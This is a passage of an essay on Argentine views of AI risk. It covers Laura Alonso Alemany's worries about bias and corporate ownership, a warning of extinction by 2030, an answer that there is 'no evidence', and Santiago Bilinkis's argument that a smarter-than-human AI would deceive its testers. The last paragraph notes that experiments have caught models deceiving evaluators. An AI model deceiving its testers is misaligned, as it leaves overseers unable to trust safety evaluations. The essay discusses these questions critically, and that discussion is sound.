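Other Argentine specialists have taken clear positions on these questions. Laura Alonso Alemany, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba and a member of the digital rights group Fundación Vía Libre, wrote the ethics chapter in the same popular book. Fernández Slezak also contributed to the book, but he doesn't necessarily share her opinions.

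She gave several of them in early 2023 to Iván Hojman of the news agency Télam. She said the danger is that people will take what these systems produce as the only truth. Because the systems learn from historical data, they can make racism and xenophobia seem normal just as society is leaving them behind. She also expected ten jobs to disappear for every more creative and interesting one, though the article gives no basis for that ratio. Her other main concern was ownership, because few companies can afford the data and computing power to build such models. She thought these companies wanted people to become dependent on a technology they would later charge for.

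A defender of the companies could answer that developers start with historical data but then train models on human judgements of good and bad answers. The defender could add that anyone can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the name or nationality, which tests for prejudice far more thoroughly than is possible with a human official. I think this is a good reply on bias, but it makes her point about ownership more pressing, because the companies choose whose judgements count. The best counterexample to her point about ownership is LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the two models that passed the Turing test. Meta published its parameters, so outsiders can run and modify it without asking permission, but they still need expensive hardware and depend on a large company having paid to train it.

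The Argentine debate about AI's danger to humanity intensified much later, in September 2026, when newspapers covered a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. La Capital's *¿La IA puede matarnos?* (2026) reported that his statements had caused panic. The following month, in *No hay evidencia*, Menghini (2026) interviewed Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, for La Nación. In the headline, his answer on the danger to humanity is "there is no evidence". He also said that AI has gigantic potential to change our lives and that people should implement it with "conciencia", which can mean awareness or conscience.

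Ditzend is right that there is no direct evidence of AI causing human extinction, but there couldn't be any before it happened. It is more useful to ask whether there is evidence for the steps that might lead to it. The Argentine technology writer Santiago Bilinkis describes one such step in El Ciudadano's *Alguien debería frenar esto* (2026), warning that an AI more intelligent than people would easily deceive them. If he is right, reassuring test results would be least reliable for the most capable systems, which are the ones people worry about.

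Taken too far, Bilinkis's argument would make the danger impossible to disprove, because good behavior from an AI would be as suspicious as bad behavior. People who share his worry need to say what signs they would expect to see beforehand. For example, they might expect weaker models, which aren't yet good at hiding deception, to sometimes deceive their testers. Researchers have already caught models doing this in experiments designed to elicit it. That is some evidence of danger, but it falls well short of showing that AI will kill everyone by 2030.
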